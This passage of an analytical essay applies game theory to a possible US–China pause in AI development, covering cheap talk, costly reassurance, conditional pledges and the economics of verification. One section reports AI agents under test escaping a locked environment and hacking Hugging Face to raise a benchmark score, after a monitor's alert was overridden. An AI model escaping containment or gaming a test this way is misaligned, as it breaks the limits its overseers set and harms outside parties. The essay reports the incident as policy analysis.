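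|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 41.8 | 44.2 | 40.5 |
| 50 | 66.0 | 54.7 | 52.8 |

Public information made people slightly more willing to take the risk. Across all sessions, it lowered the threshold by about 2.5 points, which made a successful joint risk about 3 percentage points more likely. Groups with public information differed from each other about as much as groups with private information did, although the theory's multiple equilibria might suggest that publicity would make groups erratic.

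The theory correctly predicted how the thresholds would move when the payments changed, but some of its numbers were far from the observed results. When the safe payment was 50, people with private information took the risk at values of Y far below the predicted threshold of 66. If governments behaved the same way, they would sometimes pause where the theory predicts they would race.

The small effect of publicity seems to conflict with the butcher and baker experiment, in which a loudspeaker made people much more willing to cooperate. The difference probably lies in what people knew about each other. Heinemann and colleagues told everyone that all the others had a fairly accurate number, whereas some of the butchers and bakers did not know whether their partner had heard anything. A public signal may therefore matter most to governments while each still doubts that the other has noticed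 the danger, and much less once both have studied it closely.

A less encouraging experiment, reported in *Equilibrium Selection through Incomplete Information in Coordination Games* (Cabrales, Nagel and Armenter, 2002), tested Carlsson and van Damme's theory. According to Heinemann and colleagues, it found no significant difference between public and private information. In both cases, people settled on the equilibrium that the theory predicts for private information, which was also risk-dominant and the safest. This resembles a pause with x below one half, where racing is both safest and risk-dominant. A public signal would make such a pause possible, but the governments might still not choose it.

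Heinemann and colleagues also cite older experiments by Van Huyck and others, in which pairs of players reached the best joint outcome even in unfavourable conditions. Groups of 14 to 16 did so only after practising in easier conditions. This somewhat supports starting with a pause between two states, although the players were students with no reason to regard each other as enemies.

### AI incidents as public signals

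An AI incident is a public event in Lewis's sense only if both governments see it, each knows that the other saw it, and each expects the other to take it as evidence of danger.

Company warnings often fail the last test. In April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its unreleased Mythos model had found security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In June it called for a globally coordinated way to pause, warning that AI might soon be able to build its own successors. These statements were public, but a suspicious reader could attribute them to commercial motives. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that President Trump and his allies dismiss the AI companies' concerns as overblown or self-serving.

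An accident with an outside victim is harder to dismiss. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a locked environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to try to score higher on a cybersecurity test. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI announced on 21 July that its agents were responsible. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and paused some of its training. Neither government had much reason to suspect that OpenAI had invented the incident, because the admission embarrassed the company and the victim had already reported the break-in.

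Before these disclosures, the signs of danger were private. A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity by the agents on 27 June, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), but the staff on duty decided the test could continue. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the company learned of the break-in only a week after it happened. If OpenAI had kept quiet, Washington might eventually have learned of the break-in, but it could not have assumed that Beijing knew.

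Other incidents may have stayed secret. At a US Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Andy Kim raised the concern that companies may never report many of them (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). When companies keep incidents secret, governments are left with private estimates instead of a public signal.

### How the same incident can become a reason to race

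The break-in showed that AI agents can do harm that nobody ordered. It also showed that they are powerful hackers, which makes leading the race look more valuable. Governments could draw either conclusion, or both.

We can work out the effect on a pause in two cases, using the running example with a 50 per cent chance of detection. In the first, the incident convinces both governments that a catastrophe is 10 percentage points more likely if anyone races. In the second, it convinces them that full strategic control is worth 5 instead of 4.

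| What both governments conclude | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| Nothing new | 33% |
| Racing is more dangerous | 11% |
| Winning is worth more | 54% |
| Both | 22.5% |

A pause becomes much easier if the governments see only the danger, but if they see only the prize, the required confidence rises above one half and private doubts can prevent a pause altogether. These changes are invented, so the last row does not show that the danger would usually outweigh the prize.

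Trump's response contained both readings. A week after OpenAI's disclosure, he was weighing tighter controls while warning against falling behind China, according to *Trump weighs tighter AI controls but warns against falling behind China* (Sinkewicz, 2026). By mid-September, he was talking mainly about the prize. *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that whoever wins with AI wins. *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) reports that he also suggested winning would help address the risks, and said that "negative forces" were raising "things that won't happen".

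Hugging Face used a Chinese model to investigate the break-in by American models. Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face CEO*, treats this as support for the chief executive's view that China is winning the race in open models, which anyone can download.

At the Senate hearing, the disagreement was partly about China's likely behaviour. Marius Hobbhahn, head of the safety organisation Apollo Research, told senators, "These are our warning shots." Senator Joni Ernst answered calls for restraint by predicting, "If we pause, we're not going to see China pause." Senator Gary Peters feared a competitive disadvantage if China did not impose similar limits. Both senators' arguments can hold even if AI is dangerous. In the pause game, a government that thinks its rival will almost certainly not pause will race at any x below about 1, so a frightening incident may raise its estimate of the danger without changing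 its decision.

Senator Ruben Gallego challenged the prediction, doubting that a government that tightly restricts the internet and social media would let rogue agents operate freely. China's restrictions are a good reason to expect it to control how its companies *use* AI, but they are weaker evidence that it would stop making AI more capable, because a government can strictly control agents while training better ones.

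Leaders' reactions are public signals too. When Trump told reporters that the warnings concerned things that would not happen, Beijing learned how Washington's most powerful decision-maker interpreted the summer's events, and Washington knew that Beijing had learned this. In the model, his remark works like a reassuring report, making both governments less willing to pause even if their own experts are alarmed. Johnson (2026), in *Citing China, President Trump doubles down on hands-off approach to AI regulation*, found that administration officials consistently cited fears of Chinese dominance after a series of hacks by AI agents. Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, observed that Trump's call to leave AI "exactly where it is" contrasted even with Xi's position. Although the break-in was public, it did not lead the two governments to a shared public interpretation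 of it.

Wilkinson and colleagues expect a larger crisis to have more effect. They argue that one could create a "narrow opening" for coordination that now seems impossible, as the Chernobyl disaster did for nuclear safety rules and the 2007–08 financial crisis did for banking regulation. But an AI disaster, unlike Chernobyl, might also demonstrate the power of the system that caused it and suggest that the country with the most dangerous systems would gain a decisive advantage. They also treat COVID-19 as a cautionary tale, because the global response was disjointed even though every government saw the pandemic.

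They therefore recommend that governments agree before a crisis on which risks are unacceptable, and prepare to explain a crisis without causing panic or misattributing it. An agreed list would let each government predict how the other would classify the next incident. It would also give Washington and Beijing a clear basis for sending alerts through their new incident channel.

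## Can promises and costly gestures supply the missing confidence?

Two governments could agree completely about the danger of AI and still doubt each other's motives. Washington might suspect that Beijing wants to win the race whatever the risk, and Beijing might suspect the same of Washington. Each could try to reassure the other with a promise, or with a costly gesture that a government set on racing would not make.

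### How a small doubt about motives spreads

Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, study two states that each decide whether to build new weapons. In the case of an AI pause, each state decides whether to race. Let d be the loss from pausing while the rival races, μ the benefit of racing while the rival pauses, and c the state's own loss from racing, which can include the danger it sees in the technology. Both states know d and μ, but each knows only its own c.

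| | Rival pauses | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State pauses** | 0 | −d |
| **State races** | μ − c | −c |

A state whose c is below μ races whatever it expects its rival to do. Any other state wants to match its rival, because d is larger than the highest possible c. To pause, such a state needs confidence of at least (d − c) / (d − μ) that its rival will pause too, so a state that does not know its rival's c does not know how much confidence its rival needs. Unlike in a global game, where both governments estimate the same danger, a state here cannot infer anything about its rival's motives from its own.

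Suppose c is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, d is 2 and μ is 0.01. These numbers and the results below are this reference's own. One per cent of possible rivals would race regardless. To pause, each of the others needs to be confident enough that its rival will pause, and the confidence needed ranges from about 50 to 100 per cent. Because 1 per cent always race, no state can be more than 99 per cent sure that its rival will pause, so any state that needs more confidence than that also races. That raises the share of possible rivals that race to 3 per cent, and the same reasoning then applies to the 3 per cent.

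| Step | Highest possible confidence that the rival will pause | Share of possible states that race |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1% |
| 2 | 99% | 3% |
| 3 | 97% | 7% |
| 4 | 93% | 15% |
| 5 | 85% | 31% |
| 6 | 69% | 62% |
| 7 | 38% | 100% |

After seven steps every state races, although 99 per cent of them would have preferred a mutual pause.

Baliga and Sjöström show when this happens. Let F(c) be the probability that a state's cost is c or less. Their "multiplier condition" is that F(c) × d is at least c for every possible c. If it holds, the only equilibrium is for both states to race, however small μ is. It holds when costs are spread evenly, as in the example, and fails when states with low costs are rare enough. For example, suppose 1 per cent of possible rivals would race regardless, and all the others would pause if they were at least 80 per cent confident that the other side would too.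 Racing would spread no further, because each of them could still be 99 per cent sure that its rival would pause.

The suspicion also has to be mutual to rule out a joint pause. If one state's motives are common knowledge and it is willing enough to pause, a joint pause is again possible. A government that could prove its good faith might stop the suspicion from spreading without learning anything more about its rival.

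### How unverified talk can help

Suppose each government can state its intentions before choosing, but nobody can check the statement. Game theorists call such statements "cheap talk". Baliga and Sjöström prove that when the multiplier condition holds, states can't be relied on to say "Hawk" if they are aggressive and "Dove" if they are peaceful. Admitting to aggression would provoke a state's rival into racing, so an aggressive state would rather claim to be peaceful.

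They find a less obvious arrangement that works, with three groups of states.

| Group | Cost of racing | Statement | What it does next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Lowest | Dove | Races |
| Fairly tough | Slightly higher | Hawk | Pauses if the rival also said Hawk, otherwise races |
| Normal | Highest | Dove | Pauses if the rival also said Dove, otherwise races |

A very tough state says Dove because that gives it the best chance of racing against a rival that pauses. A normal state says Dove because saying Hawk would usually start a race. A fairly tough state says Hawk because it cares most about matching its rival. After saying Hawk, it can tell from the rival's statement exactly what the rival will do, so it avoids the gamble that normal states take when they trust a Dove. Two Hawks can pause safely because each has shown that it is not one of the states that always race.

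Normal states can trust each other because the fairly tough states have identified themselves, which leaves too few aggressive states among the Doves for suspicion to spread.

In the example, about 7 per cent of states are very tough and 11 per cent are fairly tough. When the two sides can talk, both pause 68 per cent of the time, compared with never when they cannot. In another 12 per cent of cases, a normal state pauses alone after trusting a very tough one. If 0.1 per cent of possible rivals would always race, both sides pause 88 per cent of the time. Baliga and Sjöström prove that this figure approaches 100 per cent as such states become rarer. But if 5 per cent would always race, no equilibrium of this kind exists with these payoffs.

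This result shows that talk can matter, but it is weak evidence that talk would matter in practice. Governments have no obvious reason to expect two hawkish statements to lead to a pause and a mixed pair to lead to a race. There is also an equilibrium in which states ignore all statements, and another in which statements are informative but the states pause only about half the time. Talk also cannot expose the most dangerous states. Baliga and Sjöström give the example of Hitler, who signed a naval accord with Britain in 1935 that he did not intend to respect.

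Talk also helps only with doubts about motives. It cannot fix a warning system that raises false alarms, and it is useless in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Aumann's objection to promises

Robert Aumann raised a more basic doubt about promises in *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990). A player that wants its partner to cooperate, whatever it plans to do itself, will always promise to cooperate, so the promise conveys no information about its plans.

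The running example meets Aumann's condition. The table shows what a state gains by persuading its rival to pause instead of race.

| Detection chance | State's own plan | Payoff if rival pauses | Payoff if rival races | Gain from persuading the rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | Pause | 2.50 | 0.74 | 1.76 |
| 35% | Race | 2.43 | 1.00 | 1.43 |
| 50% | Pause | 2.50 | 0.80 | 1.70 |
| 50% | Race | 2.10 | 1.00 | 1.10 |

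A state that plans to cheat gains 2.2 × (1 − d) from a successful lie, where d is again the chance of detection. The gain disappears only when detection is certain, so Aumann's objection applies at every realistic level of monitoring.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Matthew Rabin accepted Aumann's logic but suspected promises would work anyway. One reason is that in a coordination game, a state does best by keeping its promise if it expects its rival to believe it. Lying makes sense only for a state that has already decided to race, perhaps because it doubts its rival will believe its promise. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state does best by cheating when its rival believes its promise, so the rival shouldn't believe it.

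### Testing the objection

*Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000) tested Aumann's claim on 252 people in Barcelona, mostly students. They played ten rounds with anonymous, changing partners. In each pair, one person could tick a form to state which of two choices they intended to make. Both earned the most if both made the cooperative choice, but anyone who made it alone did badly. Whatever senders chose themselves, they did better if their partners cooperated, as Aumann's argument requires.

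| Arrangement | Senders who promised to cooperate | Pairs in which both cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| No messages | – | 16% |
| Sender promises, then chooses | 95% | 86% |
| Sender chooses, then promises | 82% | 38% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, sender promises, then chooses | 79% | 2% |

When the promise came first, 94 per cent of senders who promised to cooperate did so, and their partners were just as likely to cooperate. Depending on the payoffs, players had to be between 67 and 88 per cent confident in their partners for cooperation to be worthwhile. The running example with a 35 per cent chance of detection requires 79 per cent confidence, so one written promise was enough in games about as demanding as that one.

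In the prisoner's dilemma, only about one in ten senders kept their promises, and hardly anyone trusted them. People therefore did not simply feel bound by what they had written.

The order of events also mattered. When senders made their choices before writing their messages, some groups cooperated almost every time and others almost never. Charness's most cautious statistical test found no significant difference between these results and those without messages. Farrell had predicted that Aumann's objection would be stronger in this case. A government that promises to pause while a secret project is already under way resembles these senders, so its rival has good reason to ask what was happening before the promise.

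An earlier experiment by Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), reported in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, was less encouraging. They let both players send messages and concluded that their results supported Aumann. According to Charness, players announced the cooperative choice 81 per cent of the time but made it only 42 per cent of the time. Without messages, players made that choice 19 per cent of the time. When Charness used the same payoffs with a written message from one player, both cooperated in 84 per cent of pairs. He could not determine why the results differed, but suggested that written messages may be more credible than computer messages, and that two simultaneous promises may be harder to interpret than one.

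Promises therefore seem to help people who already have a reason to keep them. It is much less clear that they would help rival governments, whose officials expect deception and have far more to lose than students playing for about $10.

### Gestures that cost something

A costly gesture can be more informative than a promise if a government set on racing would be unwilling to make it. The political scientist Andrew Kydd developed this idea of costly reassurance. His 1997 model, as Baliga and Sjöström describe it, has "greedy" states that want war and "security seekers" that want peace. Over several rounds, a state's early decisions about arming can reveal which kind it is. A gesture can reassure only if a greedy state would lose more than it gained by imitating it, while a security seeker could still accept the loss.

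In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) apply the theory of such signals to AI, asking how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive lead in AI to threaten their survival. Promising this is different from promising to pause, but in both cases an aggressive state has an incentive to imitate a restrained one.

| Signal | When the state pays | Example | Can it distinguish or restrain an aggressive state? |
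|---|---|---|---|
| Tied hands | Later, only if it breaks its promise | A public commitment that damages its reputation if broken | Yes, if the penalty exceeds the gain from breaking it |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Spending resources to show good faith | No, because an aggressive state will pay too |
| Instalment cost | Later, whatever it does | Continuing to fund an expensive commitment | No, for the same reason |
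| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the money by keeping its promise | A deposit held by a third party | Yes, if the deposit is large enough |

The running example shows why sunk costs fail to prove trustworthiness. Suppose an aggressive government values full strategic control at 10 instead of 4, and the chance of detection is 50 per cent. It gets 5.4 by cheating on a pausing rival, 5.2 from a mutual pause and 2.8 from a mutual race. Luring its rival into a pause and then cheating therefore gains it 2.6 compared with a mutual race, while the restrained government in the original example gains only 1.5 from a mutual pause. If a given expense hurts both equally, the aggressive government will spend more than the restrained one to look trustworthy.

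A government could instead leave a deposit with a third party, who would keep it if the rival caught the government cheating. The aggressive government gains only 0.2 more from cheating than from keeping the pause, and if it cheats it has a 50 per cent chance of losing the deposit, so it would rather keep the pause if the deposit is above 0.4. The rival then has less need to know which kind of government it faces, because either kind would pause if the rival did.

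The necessary deposit grows quickly with the prize. If the aggressive government values control at 100, the deposit must exceed 18.4, more than seven times what the restrained government gets from a mutual pause. Patell and Guest describe a "power shift problem": a sum that seems enormous today might be trivial to a country with superior AI, which might also be able to seize the deposit back by force. They think reputation alone is probably too weak as well, because a dominant state might no longer care what others thought of it.

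A pause is somewhat easier in this respect, because a government whose rival catches it early has not yet won and can still be hurt by losing its deposit and angering its allies. But it faces that penalty only if it is caught. If the chance of detection were only 10 per cent, the government that values control at 10 would comply only if its deposit were more than 22.8.

Patell and Guest also identify a "type shift problem". A signal may accurately show what a government wants today but no longer be reliable after an election, or after the government's leaders discover how much power they could have. The problem is especially serious for an open-ended pause, which might have to last through several American presidencies. Repeated diplomatic contact can provide some evidence that intentions have not changed, although it is mostly talk.

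Patell and Guest's most practical idea for a deposit is to keep AI chips in a foreign country that could seize or destroy them if their owner broke its commitment. The owner could still use the chips remotely. This suits a pause because a government could keep running existing models on the chips, but would lose them if it cheated. They acknowledge that the United States seems very unlikely to accept this today.

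### What AI companies pledged in 2026

AI companies and their leaders have mostly offered conditional pledges, which require nothing of them until others act. In an early example, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei said at Davos in January that they would support a pause if every competitor joined.

In June, Anthropic went further in *When AI builds itself*, writing that it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if suitable verification systems existed and other developers at or near the frontier "also did so in a verifiable manner". It said a meaningful pause would need several well-resourced labs in several countries to stop under the same conditions. The pause would also need rules for what starts it, what ends it and who decides.

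These conditions did not require Anthropic to do anything. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* observed that there was no way to confirm that rivals had stopped, no agreed thresholds, and no body with the standing to call a pause. Goldstein, in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, noted that the company's discussion never mentioned China, which he thinks is unlikely to take part.

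*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, September 2026) proposed a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees, companies in democracies would coordinate limits on the pace of progress, and democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed unilaterally only to the first step. Amodei also wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

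The evaluators are the most informative part of the plan, because a company that wanted to cheat would have more to lose by letting them in. Amodei (2026) reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with some by November. But the same essay calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly on the grounds that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. It also says that the United States should maintain export controls while seeking coordination with China. A Chinese official comparing the essay with the June statement could reasonably wonder whether Anthropic would still pause if its conditions were met.

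Suspicious readers could also point to commercial motives. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) noted that the June report came days after Anthropic had reportedly filed to go public at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A leader that persuades everyone to slow down may keep its lead, so its pledge is weaker evidence of restraint than the same pledge from a company that is behind.

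### How everyone can keep a conditional pledge without pausing

Suppose two companies each pledge to pause if the other verifiably pauses. Both keep their pledges if they both pause, but also if they both race, because then neither pledge takes effect. The pledges rule out only the outcomes in which one company pauses and the other sees this but keeps racing. Both pausing and both racing remain possible, as in a coordination game, even if it is common knowledge that both companies are sincere.

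A pledge to follow can still be valuable if one side is willing to go first. In the running example, suppose a state expects its rival to race unless the state itself stops first. With a 50 per cent chance of detection, stopping is worth 2.5 if the rival follows and 0.8 if it does not, while continuing to race is worth 1.0. The state should stop if it sees at least a 12 per cent chance that its rival will follow, compared with the 33 per cent it would need if both had to choose at once. With a 35 per cent chance of detection, moving first lowers the requirement from 79 to 15 per cent.

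These calculations assume that the rival can see the first state stop, that the first state loses no important ground while it waits, and that the rival is telling the truth. Aumann's objection applies here too, because a rival planning to exploit the pause would make the same pledge.

Going first works less well with more parties. If five companies each pledge to pause once the other four have, four would have to pause voluntarily before the fifth was obliged to. Anthropic's pledge has this form, since it depends on the other developers at or near the frontier. The company considered a unilateral pause and concluded that it would mainly change who was in the lead. A treaty can avoid the problem with a clause that brings all the pledges into force together.

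### The view that coordination is easy

Katja Grace, who writes for the research group AI Impacts, thinks people exaggerate these difficulties. *An easy coordination problem?* (Grace, 2026) points out that Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Hassabis and Amodei all say AI poses a huge risk while racing to build it. Grace asks whether a pause would really fail to happen if the four discussed it and decided they wanted one. They are rich, powerful and unusually capable, and she thinks they could probably win over the other people they needed and work out the details of verification. She also doubts that China's leader is beyond reach, and asks whether he would refuse to talk to them or whether they have nothing he wants.

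Grace is right that the theory does not make failure inevitable. In Charness's experiment, a single promise was usually enough, and the calculation above shows that a credible pledge to follow can make going first worthwhile even for a fairly distrustful state. Altman and Musk also showed signs of willingness after she wrote in April. According to Karpf, both responded favourably to Amodei's September essay.

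Grace's argument is weaker on what would have to follow such a conversation. Amodei says that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, and in September President Trump rejected a slowdown. Grace also treats verification as a detail that capable people could work out, whereas Anthropic considers it much harder than in earlier arms control because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos.

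## How does verification change the confidence a pause requires?

A government can pause with less trust in its rival if it would probably detect a secret advance in time to respond. It would lose less if it ended up pausing alone, and its rival would gain less by cheating. Verification therefore lowers the confidence a pause requires, while a promise can only raise a government's confidence that its rival will pause. How much verification lowers the requirement depends on how quickly monitoring detects cheating and how long a cheater would need to gain a decisive lead.

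### The response window

Gan, whose payoffs supply the running example, models a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both stop advancing, then the follower secretly resumes. The leader must discover this and restart its own programme before the follower reaches the level where the leader stopped. The response window is the time the follower needs to catch up, minus the time the leader needs to restart.

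At the start of the pause, the follower needs 12 months to catch up, twice its six-month lag. It advances partly through its own research and partly by absorbing what the leader already knows. Absorption supplies 81 per cent of its progress at first but contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower slows down as it catches up. Gan takes the lag and the catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, not from measurements of the United States or China.

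Monitoring in the model produces findings at random moments, at an average rate of m per month. If the window lasts w months, the detection chance is:

d = 1 − e^(−mw)

With a 12-month window, the 32 per cent detection chance that deters a calculating state requires only one finding every 31 months on average. A rival that gambles regardless would still succeed 68 per cent of the time. Cutting that success rate to 10 per cent would take six times as much monitoring.

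### What governments would pay for monitoring

Monitoring that produces m findings per month lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 before this reduction and a mutual race is worth 1.0, so neither country will accept a reduction of more than 1.5 to have the pause. This limits monitoring to 0.056 findings per month.

A pause is possible only if some level of monitoring is both strong enough to deter cheating and cheap enough for both countries to accept:

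0.383 / w ≤ m ≤ 0.056

The left side is the deterrence condition. Compared with a mutual race, undetected cheating is worth 2.2 more and a mutual pause is worth 1.5 more, and 0.383 is the natural logarithm of 2.2 / 1.5. The right side is the participation condition. The two limits meet when the window is 6.89 months, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, effective monitoring costs more than the pause is worth.

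### Why the window shrinks

Both countries' capabilities stay frozen during the pause, but their stocks of chips keep growing. Gan assumes that compute, or total processing power, doubles every six months. A secret programme that starts later therefore has more compute and catches up faster. Catching up takes 8.6 months if the programme starts one year into the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two years. Inspections that always found a cheat within ten months would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later, even though the visible gap between the countries would be the same.

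The window reaches 6.89 months at month 18.9. After that, at least one country would refuse to pay for the monitoring needed to deter cheating. For a planned pause of 36 months, the table shows how this date moves when one assumption changes.

| Assumption | Last month at which a pause can hold |
|---|---|
| Gan's main example | 18.9 |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
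| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader but is still six months behind | Never possible |
| Both countries carry out the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

The model stops applying at month 31.8, because the planned restart would then come before a cheat could catch up. Shared safety research makes the pause itself less dangerous, which raises the value of keeping it and makes cheating less tempting.

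In this model, each month that a slow bureaucracy adds to the leader's restart shortens the pause by about four months. The row with equal compute suggests that a pause between well-matched rivals needs cheaper monitoring from the first day. A follower with the leader's compute would catch up in 4.4 months. Halving the monitoring cost lowers the critical window to 3.45 months, which makes such a pause possible.

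The dates also depend on what counts as a decisive breakout. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day overtakes the paused leader. But if the leader restarts on schedule at month 36, it is still the first to reach the model's final milestone, AI that outperforms human scientists in every field. These dates therefore matter only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, for example because a state could use it before its rival recovered.

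The catch-up time shrinks during a pause only because compute grows, so it would not shrink if neither country added chips. It would also be longer from the start, since even halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it from 12 months to 13.3. An agreement that limited the number of chips as well as their use could therefore last longer.

### From detection chance to required confidence

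Under Gan's conditions, a pause can be an equilibrium, but mutual racing is also an equilibrium unless detection is certain. Gan notes that the result does not determine which of the two will happen. Two governments that suspect each other may therefore still race, even when monitoring is good enough to deter cheating.

The running example's payoffs show how much suspicion a pause can survive. If the rival pauses, a state gains 2.2d − 0.7 by pausing instead of racing. If the rival races, it loses 0.4(1 − d). Putting these into the formula for required confidence, L / (G + L), gives:

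required confidence = 0.4(1 − d) / (1.8d − 0.3)

This formula and the figures derived from it are this reference's own arithmetic, not Gan's.

| Detection chance | Required confidence |
|---|---|
| 32% | 100% |
| 35% | 79% |
| 42% | 50% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 80% | 7% |

Below 32 per cent, the game is a prisoner's dilemma and no amount of confidence is enough. Between 32 and 42 per cent, a pause is an equilibrium but a fragile one, because each government has to think the other is more likely to pause than to race, and small private doubts can spread as described earlier. Above 42 per cent, pausing is risk-dominant, and doubts about the other side's doubts matter much less.

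The first improvements in monitoring reduce the required confidence the most. Raising the detection chance from 32 to 42 per cent cuts the required confidence by 50 percentage points, while raising the detection chance from 50 to 80 per cent cuts it by only 26.

In Gan's model, both countries prefer the least monitoring that deters cheating, because any more adds cost without benefit. This is reasonable if each is certain that the other will comply. But this minimum gives a detection chance of exactly 32 per cent, at which only certainty is enough to support a pause, so the cheapest workable system is also the one that needs the most trust.

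Reaching 42 per cent takes about 44 per cent more monitoring. At the start of the pause, each country's monitoring cost rises from 0.86 to 1.24, so the net value of the pause falls from 1.64 to 1.26. That is still better than the 1.0 from a mutual race.

### How long a pause can tolerate doubt

The shrinking window also affects the required confidence well before month 18.9. The table assumes that both countries buy the most monitoring either would accept and that their windows are equal, so each has the same chance of catching the other. Gan derives only the follower's window and sets the leader's at 12 months.

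| Month of the pause | Window (months) | Highest affordable detection chance | Required confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 49% | 36% |
| 6 | 10.25 | 43% | 47% |
| 12 | 8.61 | 38% | 65% |
| 18 | 7.10 | 33% | 94% |
| 24 | 5.74 | 27% | No pause possible |

At Gan's prices, the 50 per cent detection chance used in many of the earlier examples is slightly out of reach even on the first day. A 42 per cent chance needs a window of about 9.9 months, and interpolating between months 6 and 12 shows the window falling below that length near month 7. From then until month 18.9, the pause can still hold, but it requires governments to be increasingly sure of each other.

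The month 7 date depends on the assumption that the two windows are equal. If the leader's window stays at 12 months while the follower's shrinks, the two countries need different amounts of confidence. Pausing is risk-dominant as long as the two amounts add up to less than 100 per cent, which they do until about month 12. By then the follower needs about 60 per cent and the leader about 40.

Two equally capable countries would have less time. In one case Gan considers, a breakout between equals becomes decisive once it makes as much progress as normal development would in the first 12 months after AI learns to automate machine-learning engineering. Such a pause can hold until month 12.4, but by the same arithmetic it stops being risk-dominant around month 4.5. Cheaper monitoring has a much larger effect than any of these changes. If monitoring cost half as much, the pause in the main example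 with equal windows would stay risk-dominant until about month 28.

All these dates are somewhat optimistic, because a country that pays the maximum for monitoring gains nothing from the pause on average, even if everyone complies. Suppose instead that the countries buy just enough monitoring for a 42 per cent chance of detection at the start. They pay 1.24 in advance for a pause that is worth 1.5 more than a race. If a failed pause means that both countries race after paying, joining is worthwhile only if a government thinks the agreement is at least 83 per cent likely to hold. Once it has paid, it needs only 50 per cent confidence to keep the pause. Expensive verification can therefore reduce the trust needed to keep an agreement but increase the trust needed to sign one.

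### When the threat to resume is not believable

Detecting cheating deters it only if the cheater is worse off as a result. In Gan's model, the only response is to restart development, so the victim must prefer a contested race to continued waiting. In the running example it does, with a payoff of 1.0 from racing and 0.6 from waiting.

Verification can fail to deter cheating if a race looks too deadly. In the example, the chance of catastrophe when both countries race is 40 per cent. If it were above about 53 per cent and everything else stayed the same, then by this reference's calculation a government that discovered a secret advance would do better to keep waiting. Its rival could predict this and would have no reason to fear being caught, so even perfect monitoring would not deter it.

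When Gan's game uses the catastrophe risks from the scenario behind the model, a race that begins at the start of the pause has an 80 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, so the leader's threat to restart is not credible. Safety research during the pause gradually lowers this risk, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months. At the main example's monitoring cost, a pause can hold from month 6.1 to month 10.4, so an agreement would need some other way to survive the first six months.

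A lower estimate of the danger causes the opposite problem. If a race has a 28 per cent chance of catastrophe, the threat to restart is credible immediately, but the pause prevents less harm and so justifies less monitoring. The pause can then hold only through month 0.1, or through month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much.

Fear of AI therefore does not help a pause in every case. As the second section showed, a government that puts the danger of racing alone above 34 per cent has no wish to exploit a pausing rival. But fear weakens a pause when a government thinks it could race alone fairly safely and that its rival would be too afraid of a two-sided race to respond by racing. Penalties that do not require the victim to race, such as a deposit held by a third party, would avoid this weakness, but Gan's model does not include them.

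### What monitors can see at known data centres

Nobody has measured the chance of detecting a whole secret AI programme. The available evidence covers parts of the problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides the problem in two. Monitors have to check that declared data centres are doing only what their owners say, and rule out large-scale computing anywhere else.

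Recent tests at declared sites are encouraging. During AI training, chips alternate about once a second between heavy computation and lighter communication, which creates a rhythm in the power they draw. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a passive meter, outside the owner's control, on a data centre's power supply. When the owner did not try to hide training runs, the meter detected at least 96 per cent of them in any five-minute period, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. Against the most effective disguise they tried, it detected at least 87 per cent of runs within a day, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent.

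The data came from a model of a data centre, not a real one, and other machinery with a similar rhythm could trigger the detector. Still, a day is very short compared with a response window of several months. Even if real meters performed half as well, the chance of catching a government that used its declared data centres for secret training would probably be far above 42 per cent.

*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reports a laboratory test that supports the same conclusion. Kimpson recorded the current drawn by one Nvidia chip while it did permitted work, and set up a detector to flag anything that looked different. The detector caught all 188 episodes of training hidden within permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds.

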